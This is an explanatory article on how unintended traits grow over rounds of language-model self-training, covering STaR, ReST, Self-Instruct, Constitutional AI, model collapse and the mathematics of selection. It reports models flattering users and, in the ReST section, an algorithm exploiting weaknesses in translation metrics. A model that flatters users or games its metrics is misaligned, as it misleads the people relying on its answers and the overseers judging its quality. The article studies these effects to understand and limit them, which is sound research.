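# Amplification of unintended traits when models train on their own generated data

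## How do models come to train on their own output?

Amplification of unintended traits is the growth of an unwanted behavioural tendency in a language model over repeated rounds of training on text that the model, or an earlier version of it, wrote, graded or selected. A trait is any tendency that an evaluator can measure, such as how often a model flatters its user (sycophancy), how far its confidence exceeds its accuracy, what it assumes about nurses and engineers, or whether it has a preference for owls. Developers train some traits in deliberately, but the concern is that unintended ones might grow a little with each version.

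A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across trillions of tokens of text. The pretrained model can continue documents but does not dependably follow instructions, so developers train it further in stages known together as post-training. The simplest of these is supervised finetuning (SFT), which trains the model to reproduce given responses token by token. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) shows that every token in an SFT example contributes to the weight update with the same coefficient, 1. SFT therefore trains the model on a verbal tic just as strongly as on a sound argument in the same response.

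Reinforcement learning uses scores instead. The model produces a complete response, called a rollout. A reward function scores it, and training makes high-scoring rollouts more likely. The score may come from a reward model fitted to people's choices between pairs of responses, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In mathematics and programming, it can come from checking the answer or running the code. Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs no separate reward model. It trains on pairs of responses to make the chosen one more likely relative to the rejected one, while a penalty keeps the model near a reference copy. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces the computing resources needed for any of this finetuning by leaving the original weights fixed and training a small low-rank addition to them.

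A teacher model generates text that a student model trains on. The two are often the same network at different times. When each model in a sequence trains on data from the one before it, each model is called a generation. The whole sequence, starting with the first model to produce data, is called a lineage.

### The loop, and where a trait gets in

Nearly every pipeline described below repeats the same steps. Someone supplies prompts, a model generates responses, and a person, another model or an automated check selects or grades them. Training then makes the model more likely to produce responses like those that were selected or graded highly, and the updated model generates the data for the next round.

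The prompts determine which situations the student trains on. Wang, Kordi and colleagues found in *Self-Instruct* (2022) that when GPT-3 wrote its own training examples, it favoured inputs that all had the same answer. For a task about detecting grammatical errors, it usually wrote grammatical sentences. The teacher's responses also contain its habits of tone, length and phrasing, which the student learns during SFT along with the content.

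Grading can bring out a trait that was barely present before. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues trained an assistant against a grader built partly from a model's own judgements. Too much of this training made the assistant answer hostile prompts with stock reassurance, such as telling users that they were "valid, valued, and cared for", a phrase nobody had written into the goals. When the grading model reasoned aloud before choosing, the probabilities it assigned were close to 0 or 1, and a model trained on them gave more extreme responses. Restricting the probabilities to between 0.4 and 0.6 made the trained model's behaviour steadier.

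OpenAI's *where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how a small trait grew as models trained on their own output. Training rewarded a playful style, and some of the rewarded examples contained a distinctive word. The word then appeared more often in rollouts, the company used rollouts as SFT data, and the next model produced the word even more readily. A search of the SFT data for GPT-5.5 found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin", and further investigation found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. This account is the developer's reconstruction after the event, and it makes the route plausible but doesn't measure how much each step contributed.

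### The main pipelines

Self-training on checked answers is the oldest of the pipelines that matter here, and the Self-Taught Reasoner, which Zelikman, Wu and colleagues introduced in *STaR* (2022), set the pattern. The researchers took GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions that came with answers but no worked reasoning. Then they proceeded as follows:

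1. Ten worked examples in the prompt led the model to write out its reasoning, a "rationale", before each answer.
2. The researchers kept the rationales that ended in the correct answer and threw away the others.
3. For each question the model had failed, they supplied the correct answer as a hint and had the model write a rationale leading to it.
4. They finetuned the original GPT-J on everything they had kept, with the hints removed, and used the resulting model to write the next batch.

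They stopped when accuracy levelled off at 72.5 per cent. Prompting alone had given 36.6 per cent, and a GPT-J finetuned directly on the answers reached 60.0 per cent.

The filter in step 2 checks only the final answer. With five options, a blind guess is right about a fifth of the time, so a good deal of bad reasoning gets through, and Zelikman and colleagues print examples of rationales that do little more than restate the question. They also warn that the method will amplify any bias that is useful for solving the dataset, and that hints add to the problem by drawing out biased answers the model would not have reached unaided. They predicted this from the method's design, and the only evidence they presented alongside it was a few encouraging examples in which the model ignored irrelevant mentions of gender. Another side effect, worse calibration, has since become a research subject of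 its own. Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right, usually measured by expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between the two. *EpiCaR* (2026), which still uses STaR as its baseline, reports that STaR often improves accuracy but makes calibration much worse.

Gulcehre, Le Paine and colleagues (2023) replaced the right-or-wrong check with a graded score in *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, which applied the method to machine translation. In a "Grow" step, the model produced many translations of each source sentence. In the "Improve" steps, the researchers finetuned the model on translations scoring above a threshold, then raised the threshold and finetuned again on the smaller, higher-scoring set that remained. On a German-to-English benchmark, the average score rose from 70.9 with ordinary supervised training to 77.8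 after one Grow step and 83.1 after two. The same scoring model both selected the data and measured the gain, so some of the apparent improvement could have come from quirks of the scorer. Human raters also preferred ReST's translations to the baseline's, which makes this less of a concern here. However, the researchers noticed that a standard reinforcement learning algorithm quickly learned to exploit weaknesses in two other translation metrics.

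Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, went back to a yes-or-no check and applied it to larger models, Google's PaLM 2 family. Their version, ReST-EM, samples 32 solutions to each mathematics problem or 64 to each programming problem, keeps at most ten correct ones per problem so that easy problems do not swamp the set, finetunes, and repeats. They give the rule for the training data at each round in one line:

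qₜ₊₁(y | x) ∝ r(x, y) · pₜ(y | x)

Here pₜ(y | x) is the probability that the current model gives response y to prompt x, r is the reward, and qₜ₊₁ is the distribution that the next model learns to match. When r is either 0 or 1, qₜ₊₁ is the current model's distribution with the failures removed. A habit unrelated to correctness appears in qₜ₊₁ as often as in the current model's responses, while a habit that tends to accompany correct answers appears more often.

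Repeating the process brought limited gains. On the mathematics benchmark, the larger model scored 41 per cent after the second round and 41.9 after the third, compared with 40.3 after a single round with three times as many samples. On programming, most of the gain came in the first round and performance fell in later rounds. Singh and colleagues suspect that the model was overfitting a small set of problems. In preliminary experiments, they also tried STaR's hints, which produced many more solutions with correct answers but faulty reasoning. More recent work has kept the filter but changed what follows it. *ReST-RL* (2025) uses rewards to select promising partial solutions, then has the model write new continuations from them and trains on these by reinforcement learning.

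All of these methods need problems with checkable answers, whereas Self-Instruct has the model write the tasks as well as the answers. Wang, Kordi and colleagues wrote 175 example tasks by hand. They showed GPT-3 eight tasks at a time, six human-written and two from its own earlier output, and had it continue the list with new instructions. GPT-3 then wrote inputs and answers for each. Automatic filters removed instructions that overlapped too closely with existing ones, were too long or too short, or mentioned things like images that a text model cannot handle. The researchers finetuned GPT-3 itself on the remaining 52,445 instructions. Its score on a benchmark of unfamiliar tasks rose from 6.8 to 39.9, close to the 40.8 scored by an early InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained with human demonstrations.

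Those filters check for duplication and format, but not for whether an answer is true or fair. When one of the researchers reviewed 200 sampled tasks by hand, only 58 per cent of the outputs were correct and acceptable. Wang, Kordi and colleagues were concerned that this kind of iterative procedure could amplify social stereotypes, and they saw the lopsided exercises as a sign of the model's prior biases. They did not run the loop far enough to find out whether such amplification occurs.

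Constitutional AI uses model-written revisions and model judgements as training data. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic began with an assistant trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts designed to elicit harmful replies. The assistant criticised its reply under a principle drawn at random from a list of sixteen, then rewrote it, repeating the process for up to four revisions. The researchers finetuned a pretrained model on the revisions, mixed with ordinary helpful answers. In a second stage, the finetuned model wrote two replies to each prompt, and a separate feedback model chose between them, again under a written principle. The researchers trained a preference model on those choices and on human judgements of helpfulness, then used it to supply the reward for reinforcement learning. No person labelled any reply for harm. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions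 were still generally less harmful than the originals.

Grading by AI has since become common, partly because it costs much less than grading by people. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) calls it a major trend and notes that designers choose principles specific enough to encode at least some of their own preferences. A constitution is therefore another way for human bias to enter training, and the grading model can add its own bias when it interprets the constitution.

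Distillation, the fourth pipeline, trains a student on the output of a different and usually stronger teacher. Singh and colleagues finetuned the small PaLM 2 model on the large one's solutions to about 5,000 problems. The small model did better than when it was finetuned on human-written solutions, even with only one generated solution per problem. Developers also use teachers from other model families. *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (2023) recounts that Alpaca, an early open assistant, was trained on answers by OpenAI's text-davinci-003 to questions generated with the Self-Instruct method. Within a single company, the teacher is often the previous model. It may write or rank the candidate responses for preference training, so its successor can pick up its preferences even without training on any text it wrote. A close relationship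 between teacher and student also matters because of subliminal learning, in which a trait passes through data that has no visible connection to it.

The last route can occur without anyone planning it. People post generated text online, and developers scrape the web for pretraining data. No grader scores the outputs, but people still select them by publishing some and discarding others, and nobody records the criteria. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, imitate this route by having models write free-form documents and finetuning their successors on them. They acknowledge that the experiment is many orders of magnitude smaller than real pretraining.

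### How much of the data is model-written?

Roe and colleagues say that synthetic SFT data and generated text on the web are both growing, but they don't estimate the share of either. A single percentage would be misleading because the proportion depends heavily on the stage of training.

In reinforcement learning, every response that a model trains on is one of its own rollouts, and outside influence comes through the prompts and the reward. Developers now rely heavily on this stage. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in 2025, showed that rewarding correct final answers could bring out long chains of reasoning in a base model without any human-written reasoning to imitate. The prompts can be mostly synthetic too. In the 2022 reinforcement learning runs for Constitutional AI, models had written about 1.11 million of the 1.28 million prompts. Supervised fine-tuning can also include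 a company's own model output. The data for GPT-5.5, a current commercial model from OpenAI, contained enough rollouts from the company's own models to carry a verbal tic.

People now do less of the grading as well as less of the writing. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes this process as a ladder with five rungs. On the first, people judge each response. The second uses reusable graders that people have designed or trained, the third uses rewards that need no human evaluation, and on the fourth the system generates its own tasks and environments. On the fifth, which the survey treats as an ideal type, the model, its rewards and its tasks all develop together. Some methods on the middle rungs use a self-reward, a training signal that the model computes from its own judgement, its confidence, or agreement among its own answers.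 An answer that counts as correct only because the model produced it or voted for it is called a pseudo-label. Approval from a grader that shares the model's mistakes is weak evidence that an answer is correct. Yang and colleagues warn that feedback becomes more vulnerable to such correlated errors as it depends less on independent evidence, and they list "feedback drift" among the risks.

### Restarted and continual training

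Two lineages that use the same prompts and the same filter can still differ in which weights each round starts from, and this difference matters a great deal.

```
Restarted training
  original model + data from generation 1  →  generation 2
  original model + data from generation 2  →  generation 3

Continual training
  generation 1   + data from generation 1  →  generation 2
  generation 2   + data from generation 2  →  generation 3
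```

Under restarted training, only the data carry a trait forward. If the trait affects one generation's output too weakly, the next generation won't acquire it, because it starts from a model that never had the trait. Under continual training, the weights also carry the trait, and each round of finetuning adds to the effects of earlier rounds.

*AdaSTaR* (2025) sorts the descendants of STaR into "resetting" methods, which restart from the original model each round, and "accumulating" methods, which continue from the previous one, and finds several of each. The inventors chose between these designs for practical reasons unrelated to traits. Zelikman and colleagues restarted from the original GPT-J every time to avoid overfitting. Gulcehre and colleagues continued from the previous model at a lower learning rate, because each rise in the threshold left them with less data and large models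 overfit small datasets quickly. They also left the original human-made examples in the mixture to keep the model from straying.

Singh and colleagues compared restarted and continual training using a PaLM 2 model trained on one set of programming problems. The two methods gave similar results on that set, but the restarted model did substantially better on HumanEval, a programming benchmark outside the training data. They tested programming skill, not sycophancy or bias, but the results indicate that continual training changes a model in ways that a test on the target task would not detect.

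### Transfer, amplification, decay and collapse

When researchers and journalists say a model "inherits" or "reinforces" a trait, they may be describing any of several outcomes. The invented figures below show how these outcomes differ. Suppose an evaluator scores a trait from 0 to 100, and a model with no special training scores 10.

| Pattern | Gen. 1 | Gen. 2 | Gen. 3 | Gen. 4 | Gen. 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
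| Transfer, at the first step only | 60 | 30 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Amplification | 40 | 49 | 58 | 70 | 82 |
| Maintenance | 60 | 58 | 61 | 60 | 59 |
| Decay | 60 | 47 | 35 | 24 | 15 |
| Model collapse: trait score | 60 | 61 | 59 | 60 | 60 |
| Model collapse: distinct answers per 100 samples | 90 | 71 | 44 | 20 | 6 |

Transfer means that the teacher's trait appears in the student at any strength. In the first row the student scores 30, half the teacher's level, which still counts as transfer because the untrained model scores 10. To establish transfer, an experimenter needs a comparison student whose teacher lacked the trait, since the finetuning itself might otherwise account for the rise. An experiment with one teacher and one student can show transfer convincingly, but it doesn't show what happens to the trait over a longer lineage.

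Amplification, maintenance and decay describe that longer course. The trait becomes stronger over the generations, stays about level, or weakens. Scores wobble from run to run, so the word "stronger" needs a threshold, and Roe and colleagues supply one. They write s(M) for the trait score of model M, and for each model Mⱼ trained after the first data-producing model, M_seed, they calculate

Δⱼ = s(Mⱼ) − s(M_seed).

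A lineage counts as amplifying if Δⱼ reaches at least 15 points, on a scale that runs to 100, in the fourth round after the seed model or any later round. An early jump that fades before then does not qualify. A trait that stays constant at 60 does not qualify either, although a model that flatters its users at that level may do a lot of harm.

Model collapse is a loss of variety over repeated training on generated data, in which rare content disappears and outputs become more alike. A trait measurement can miss it completely. In the two rows of the table, the average score stays flat while the number of distinct answers falls from 90 to 6. Collapse and amplification can also occur together. A model that answers every question with the same lucky-charm emojis would score very high for superstitious optimism and would have lost most of its ability to say anything else. Roe and colleagues therefore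 score each response for coherence as well as for the trait.

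## Why would a trait grow from one generation to the next?

A model learns from a finite sample of its predecessor's outputs, and in most pipelines a grader or a user has already discarded some of them. The model also has tendencies of its own that affect what it learns from the sample. Each of these factors can change how common a trait is, but not all of them change it in a consistent direction. The mathematics is simplest for a trait that an output either shows or doesn't, such as flattery in a reply. Below, q is the share of outputs that show the trait.

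### Copying and chance

Suppose a model flatters its user in a share q of its replies, and the next model trains on n of those replies taken at random. Suppose also that the new model copies perfectly, reproducing whatever share it finds in its data. The number of flattering replies in the sample follows the binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a weighted coin. The new share q′ therefore has

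expected value = q
variance = q(1 − q)/n

The average rate across lineages does not change, although the rate in any single lineage drifts randomly. If q is 10 per cent and n is 1,000, the standard deviation is about one percentage point after one generation and three points after ten. Roe and colleagues call a lineage amplifying only after a rise of 15 points, so copying noise this small would almost never qualify.

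Given enough generations, random drift either eliminates a trait or spreads it to every output. Once a sample happens to contain no flattery, a model that only copies its training data can't bring it back, and once every reply flatters, it can't produce one that doesn't. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) shows that every such lineage finishes at 0 or 100 per cent, and that the probability of finishing at 100 per cent equals the trait's starting share. A trait that starts in 10 per cent of outputs therefore disappears from nine lineages in ten, on average, and takes over the tenth. The average across lineages is still 10 per cent, but each lineage has lost its variety. If q is the trait's current share, a simple measure of that variety is q(1 − q), and its expected value is multiplied by 1 − 1/n every generation. Geneticists know this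 process as the Wright-Fisher model of genetic drift, a parallel that *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (2024) also draws.

With large samples, the process is slow. Suresh and colleagues prove that a word occurring c times in the original data survives k rounds with a probability of at least 1 − e^(−c/k). A word that occurs once has about a 63 per cent chance of surviving the first round, and a word that occurs 100 times has at least the same chance of surviving 100 rounds. These results cover very simple distributions and near-ideal learners, not large neural networks. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) describes the process as a random walk and finds that how far it strays depends most on how the sample size changes over the generations.

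### From drift to model collapse

Shumailov and colleagues made this loss of variety widely known in 2024. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) recounts that they trained simple statistical models and the language model OPT on recursively generated data. They found that early in the process, errors accumulate and the model moves away from the true distribution, and that later, rare events disappear permanently. The researchers concluded that developers need to keep adding fresh human data.

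Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied the same year that the outcome depends on whether the old data are kept. In the basic version of the loop, each generation's output replaces everything before it. If the original data stay in the training set and generated data accumulate beside them, the error stays bounded, according to Liu and Han's summary in *Break Step* (2026). *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a later proof that synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows, even when they make up only 0.1 per cent of it. Both results can hold, because an error can stay bounded without shrinking. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) still describes collapse as inevitable when training uses no real data.

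In experiments, the loss has often been much faster than the theory predicts, with repeated phrases appearing within ten generations. Liu and Han traced one such case to the random number generator. They trained StableLM-2-1.6B, a small open model, on 2,100 of its own continuations per generation, restarting from the original weights each time. Their sampling software gives every token in the vocabulary a random number and emits the token with the highest ratio of probability to random number. When a whole batch shares one fixed seed, every request gets the same random numbers at each position, so the software emits the same tokens in unrelated texts. Training makes those tokens more probable. If the next generation reuses the seed, the software selects them again, by a larger margin.

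The fraction of distinct four-word sequences fell from 0.98 to 0.15 after three generations with a replayed seed, and one phrase filled every sample. With a new seed for each generation, the fraction ended at 0.95, and with a separate seed for every request, it stayed above 0.99. Without the replay, five of the eight models that Liu and Han tested drifted slowly, as the theory predicts. The other three became incoherent, which counting distinct sequences did not reveal. Liu and Han also found the replayed-seed pattern in one published pipeline, but they couldn't determine how much of its reported collapse the seed caused.

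This experiment matters for traits as well as for variety. Sampling errors cancel out over the generations only if each generation makes new ones. If the same error recurs in every generation, it has the same effect as a preference, even though nobody has that preference.

### What the learner brings

Cognitive scientists studied loops of this kind before language models existed. In iterated learning, one person learns a language from another's speech, then speaks to the next learner, and so on down a chain. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, asked where such a chain ends up. Their learners begin with a prior, a probability P(h) for each hypothesis h about the language. The prior expresses how much evidence a learner would need before adopting that hypothesis. After hearing data d, the learner uses Bayes' rule to compute the posterior,

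P(h | d) = P(d | h) · P(h) / P(d)

What the learner does next turns out to be decisive. One kind of learner samples, adopting each hypothesis with its posterior probability. If the speakers in a generation already hold each hypothesis h with probability P(h), then the data they produce appear with overall probability P(d). Averaging over those data, the next learner adopts h with probability

Σ P(h | d) · P(d) = Σ P(d | h) · P(h) = P(h)

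where both sums run over all possible data. The last step works because the probabilities of all the data that h could produce add up to 1. The prior therefore reproduces itself, and chains that start elsewhere move towards it as long as learners can sometimes switch between hypotheses. The first speaker's language enters the chain once, whereas the prior affects every generation.

The other kind of learner always adopts the hypothesis with the highest posterior probability. Griffiths and Kalish compare the two kinds of learner in a world where two languages apply the same word to different sets of objects. Each learner sees one object and whether the speaker uses the word for it. Suppose half of all observations fit both languages equally well, speakers make mistakes 5 per cent of the time, and learners give language A a prior probability of 60 per cent.

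If the first person speaks language B, the formulas for samplers give language A a probability of 36 per cent after one generation, 50 per cent after two and 56 per cent after three, approaching 60 per cent in the long run. For learners who pick the best hypothesis, the long-run figure is (0.5 + 0.025)/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 95 per cent. It is higher because these learners choose A every time the evidence is ambiguous, whereas samplers choose it 60 per cent of the time. Any prior between 50 and 95 per cent in favour of A gives the same result, so a prior of 51 per cent also leads to about 95 per cent.

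A language model's prior comes from whatever makes some patterns easier for it to learn than others, including its pretraining. The theory fits fairly well when each generation is trained from the same starting model, because every generation then has the same prior. If each generation instead continues training from the previous one, the prior can change each round, and the theorem no longer applies as stated.

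It is less clear which kind of learner a language model resembles. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, argue for the best-hypothesis version. On that assumption, they prove that repeated self-training concentrates on the hypothesis the prior favours most among those that survive any filtering between generations. They tested the idea mainly by passing examples through prompts, without changing any weights. In one task, models invented acronyms, using each batch as examples for the next. The models tended to produce acronyms that were common words. When common words made up 10 per cent of the starting examples, their share rose to about 44 per cent on average, and from a start of 50 per cent it rose to 96. A filter that passed on only uncommon acronyms held the final shares to 22 and 50 per cent.

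In a test that did change the weights, Ren and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B by repeated DPO on its own responses, which another model ranked for helpfulness. The responses kept getting longer. Telling the ranking model to prefer concise answers slowed the growth. This supports the claim that filters steer the process, but it is little evidence about the prior, since the responses could have grown because the ranking model favored long answers.

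Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, treat GPT-4 as a sampler instead and use the loop to measure its prior. They showed the model the results of ten coin flips, asked how often the coin would land heads in another 100, and used the answer to simulate the next ten flips. The chains began with coins that landed heads 30, 50 or 70 per cent of the time. After 12 rounds, most of the estimates lay near 0 or 100 per cent, as they do for people. Zhu and Griffiths interpret this as GPT-4's prior. However, this test alone can't distinguish a prior from chance, because with only ten flips per round, a learner that just copied the observed frequency would also drift towards the extremes. If q is that learner's estimate of the probability of heads, the expected value of q(1 − q) would fall by about 72 per cent over 12 rounds.

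In a larger experiment, described in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) found changes that are harder to attribute to chance. They trained LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B for ten generations, each time restarting from the base model and using 50,000 self-generated passages. Irregular English verb forms declined by 42.7 per cent, and regular forms had replaced rare ones such as "wrung" by the third generation. Among sentence constructions, the rarest quarter kept 32 per cent of its original diversity, compared with 88 per cent for the most common quarter. The shift towards regular verbs also appeared in German and Turkish. Drift would remove rare forms too, but it wouldn't favour regular verbs so consistently across languages.

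One of their measures, how far sentences with similar meanings also have similar structures, rose from 0.41 in the original text to 0.47 at generation 3, then fell to 0.31 by generation 10. Proofs that a bias grows steadily do not predict this reversal, and an experiment that stopped after three generations would have found a rise instead of the eventual fall. Keeping a random 70 per cent of passages made no detectable difference, while keeping the 70 per cent that scored best on language tasks held the measure at 0.48.

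### When the likeliest answer wins

Decoding settings can also make a sampler behave more like a best-hypothesis learner. At a temperature of 1, a model samples each token with the probability it has computed. Lower temperatures raise those probabilities to the power 1/temperature and rescale them, which shifts probability from unlikely tokens to likely ones. Guo and colleagues used a temperature of 0.8, which by itself favours common forms.

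The effect compounds. Suppose a model uses one phrasing 60 per cent of the time and another 40 per cent, and each generation copies the previous one's outputs perfectly. At a temperature of 0.8, the less common phrasing falls to 38 per cent after one round, 22 per cent after five and 2 per cent after ten. This happens without anyone grading the outputs, and it starts from only a mild preference.

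Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, analyse the extreme case, in which a model always gives its most likely answer. They imagine photographs of female healthcare workers that don't reveal whether the person is a doctor or a nurse. If two-thirds of the labelled examples are nurses, the most accurate policy is to label every new photograph "nurse". When people post those labels online and a developer collects them for the next training set, the imbalance grows. A model that answered "nurse" for a random two-thirds of the photographs would be right less often, but it would keep the proportion at two-thirds.

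Taori and Hashimoto describe a learner as consistently calibrated when its outputs show a bias about as strongly as its training data do. This is a separate property from the calibration of confidence. Let δ be the largest gap that the learner opens up between its data and its outputs in one round. Let m be the number of new human-labelled examples per round, and k the number that the current model labels. If δ doesn't increase as the dataset grows, the model's total departure from the human data never exceeds

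δ × (m + k)/m

A simplified case shows where the formula comes from. Each model trains only on the newest batch, in which a fraction f = k/(m + k) of the examples carries the previous model's departure, and training adds at most δ to that. Over many rounds, the maximum total approaches δ(1 + f + f² + …) = δ/(1 − f) = δ(m + k)/m. This limit is 5δ when the model supplies 80 per cent of new labels and 2δ when it supplies half, but there is no limit when it supplies all of them.

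The experiments mostly followed this pattern. In an image dataset where half the pictures showed dogs, the classifier's answers closely matched the training proportions. After 90 rounds with 80 per cent model-made labels, its share of "dog" answers had risen by only 0.8 points. In a second task, a model labelled people in photographs of activities. For activities where about 70 per cent of the human labels were female, the first model already answered "female" 90 per cent of the time. Multiplying that 20-point gap by five gives a limit of 100 points, which allows any outcome, and the share of "female" answers reached 97 per cent within 16 rounds.

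Taori and Hashimoto compared two ways of completing sentences with GPT-2 over 13 rounds. When the model sampled from its more probable tokens, the average number of quotation marks in its text rose from 0.4 to 0.6. When it searched for the most probable continuation, the average rose from 2.5 to 5.7, above the limit they had calculated. They had estimated δ from the first model alone, which can understate it. Exaggeration can also reduce an unwanted trait. Under the search method, the share of toxic completions fell from 14.5 to 11.5 per cent, because the first model was already less toxic than its training data.

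### Selection by a judge

A judge who compares outputs can favour a trait that the model has no bias towards. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) consider an image generator that offers a user several pictures. The user keeps one, and only the kept pictures enter the next training set. They suppose that the user sees K candidates from the current model, whose distribution is pₜ, and keeps candidate x with probability proportional to exp(r(x)), where r(x) is a reward that measures the user's preference.

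An output's probability in the next dataset is its current probability multiplied by an average,

pₜ₊₁(x) = pₜ(x) · average of [ K · exp(r(x)) / (exp(r(x)) + the same term for each of the K − 1 rivals) ]

As K grows, the sum in the denominator approaches K times the average of exp(r) over the model's outputs. K cancels, leaving

pₜ₊₁(x) = pₜ(x) · exp(r(x)) / average of exp(r)

or, more briefly, pₜ₊₁(x) ∝ pₜ(x) · exp(r(x)). Each round multiplies by the same factor, so after t rounds the distribution is proportional to p₀(x) · exp(t · r(x)).

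Reinforcement learning from human feedback has a solution of the same form. It maximizes average reward minus β times a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and its ideal result is proportional to p₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β). The two expressions match when β = 1/t. Ten rounds of keeping preferred outputs are therefore equivalent to preference training with a penalty weight of one-tenth, even though the model was trained only to imitate the outputs people kept.

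Ferbach and colleagues also prove how fast the reward rises. Their lemma concerns exp(r), not r itself, and holds for any number of candidates:

average of exp(r) at t + 1 ≥ average at t + [(K − 1)/K] · (variance of exp(r) at t) / exp(r*)

Here r* is the highest reward of any output the starting model can produce. The guaranteed gain is proportional to the variance in reward, so selection works fastest when the outputs differ most in reward and stops when they all have the same reward. In the long run, the model produces only the highest-reward outputs from its original range. Under the equation, probability moves only among outputs the starting model could already produce, so an output with zero probability stays at zero.

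#### A worked example

Suppose 10 per cent of a model's replies flatter the user, and flattery raises a reply's reward by 0.5. If there are many candidate replies to choose from, each round multiplies the odds of flattery (the share of replies with the trait divided by the share without it) by exp(0.5), or about 1.649.

1. The starting odds are 0.10/0.90 = 0.111.
2. After five rounds they are 0.111 × exp(2.5) = 0.111 × 12.18 = 1.354. The share is 1.354/2.354, or about 58 per cent.
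3. After ten rounds they are 0.111 × exp(5) = 0.111 × 148.4 = 16.49. The share is 16.49/17.49, or about 94 per cent.

Now suppose that half of each round's data comes from the original distribution, in which 10 per cent of replies flatter. The new share is half of 0.10 plus half of the share after selection:

q′ = 0.05 + 0.5 × 1.649q / (1 + 0.649q)

The trait settles where q′ equals q. Multiplying out gives 0.649q² + 0.143q − 0.05 = 0, and the positive solution is 0.188, or about 19 per cent.

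| Round | Selected outputs only | Half original data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 15% | 13% |
| 2 | 23% | 15% |
| 3 | 33% | 16% |
| 5 | 58% | 18% |
| 10 | 94% | 19% |

Original data slow the growth and give it a ceiling, but the trait still nearly doubles. In the same calculation, the ceiling rises to 47 per cent if only a quarter of the data come from the original distribution, and to 78 per cent if only a tenth do. If half of each round's data were instead human text with no flattery, the trait would die out, because halving it each round would more than offset its growth by a factor of 1.649.

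The trait also grows more slowly when the judge compares fewer candidates. If the judge sees only two replies at a time, a flattering reply beats a non-flattering one 62 per cent of the time. With no original data mixed in, the share of flattering replies then reaches about 26 per cent after five rounds and 53 per cent after ten. Ferbach and colleagues describe a small number of candidates, K, as a form of regularization, meaning a restraint on how far training can move the model. They also prove a limit on how far a loop that mixes in original data can stray from its reference distribution, but the limit applies only when selected data make up a small share of the mixture, which means less than a quarter for a user who chooses among four images.

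#### Traits that the judge never intended to reward

Selection can amplify a trait that the judge isn't meant to reward. In the many-candidate equation, each round multiplies the odds of a trait by the average of exp(r) among outputs that show it, divided by the average among those that don't. For the correct-answer filters in STaR and ReST-EM, pass rates replace these averages. If answers in a confident tone pass 60 per cent of the time and hedged answers 50 per cent, the odds of a confident tone grow by a factor of 1.2 per round. If those pass rates hold, a confident tone that starts in 10 per cent of answers reaches 41 per cent after ten rounds.

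Ferbach and colleagues demonstrated the effect with CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. In each round, their model generated 50,000 images and they kept 2,500. When they rewarded images that a classifier labelled as aeroplanes, the model's output collapsed towards aeroplanes within ten rounds, as expected. Then they rewarded the classifier's confidence, whatever the class. The classes still became increasingly unequal, because its confidence was higher for some classes than others. When real images made up two-thirds of each round's data, the classes stayed roughly balanced while the average reward rose before levelling off.

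The theory assumes that the model can match any distribution exactly and that the judge's preferences stay fixed. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) relaxes the second assumption by letting users' tastes change in response to what models produce, and still finds that even a slightly preferred item comes to dominate when all the data are synthetic and selected. Imperfect copying can limit growth more. If a student picks up only part of a rare trait, the trait grows only when selection more than makes up the loss. With a reward advantage of 0.5, selection multiplies a rare trait's frequency by about 1.649, so the student must reproduce at least 61 per cent of the trait's frequency in its data to keep the trait from shrinking (0.61 × 1.649 ≈ 1).

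### Telling the mechanisms apart

Any of these mechanisms could explain a single rising curve, but they predict different results when an experimenter repeats a lineage or changes one of its conditions.

| Change to the experiment | Chance in copying | Learner's leaning | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the lineage with new random seeds | Lineages scatter up and down | Most move the same way | Most move the same way |
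| Start some lineages high and others low | Each wanders from its own start | They converge | Both move towards what the judge rewards |
| Train on more samples per round | Movement shrinks | Samplers reach the same level, usually more slowly | Direction stays the same |
| Keep a random subset instead of the best outputs | Slightly more scatter | Little change in direction | The push disappears |
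| Reverse the judge's preference | No effect | No effect | Direction reverses |

Comparing high and low starts is especially useful for a trait that a researcher deliberately installs. If the seed model flatters in 60 per cent of replies and the untouched base model in 10 per cent, pure copying keeps later generations scattered around 60 per cent, while a restarted sampler falls back towards 10. A steady climb above 60 would require either a learner that favours flattery or a filter that selects for it. Experiments with installed traits can therefore test whether copying alone explains a change in the trait, if they follow several lineages and include a version without selection.

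Selection should also make a rare trait spread slowly at first, fastest when about half of the outputs show it, and slowly again when nearly all do. In the worked example, the trait gains 13 percentage points over the first two rounds and 12 in the fifth round alone. An auditor who compares only neighbouring generations could mistake each early increase for noise, even though the trait's odds grow by 65 per cent every round.

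## Do deliberately planted traits grow over repeated training?

Researchers who plant a trait themselves know how strong it was at the start and can track it over later rounds. Roe and colleagues at the University of Chicago published the most direct such test in May 2026. They planted seven traits in open models and scored more than 1,000 models along the resulting lineages. In most lineages, the trait faded or stayed about level. It grew reliably in only one setting, where each round of training started from the previous model's weights and rewarded that model's answers over the original model's.

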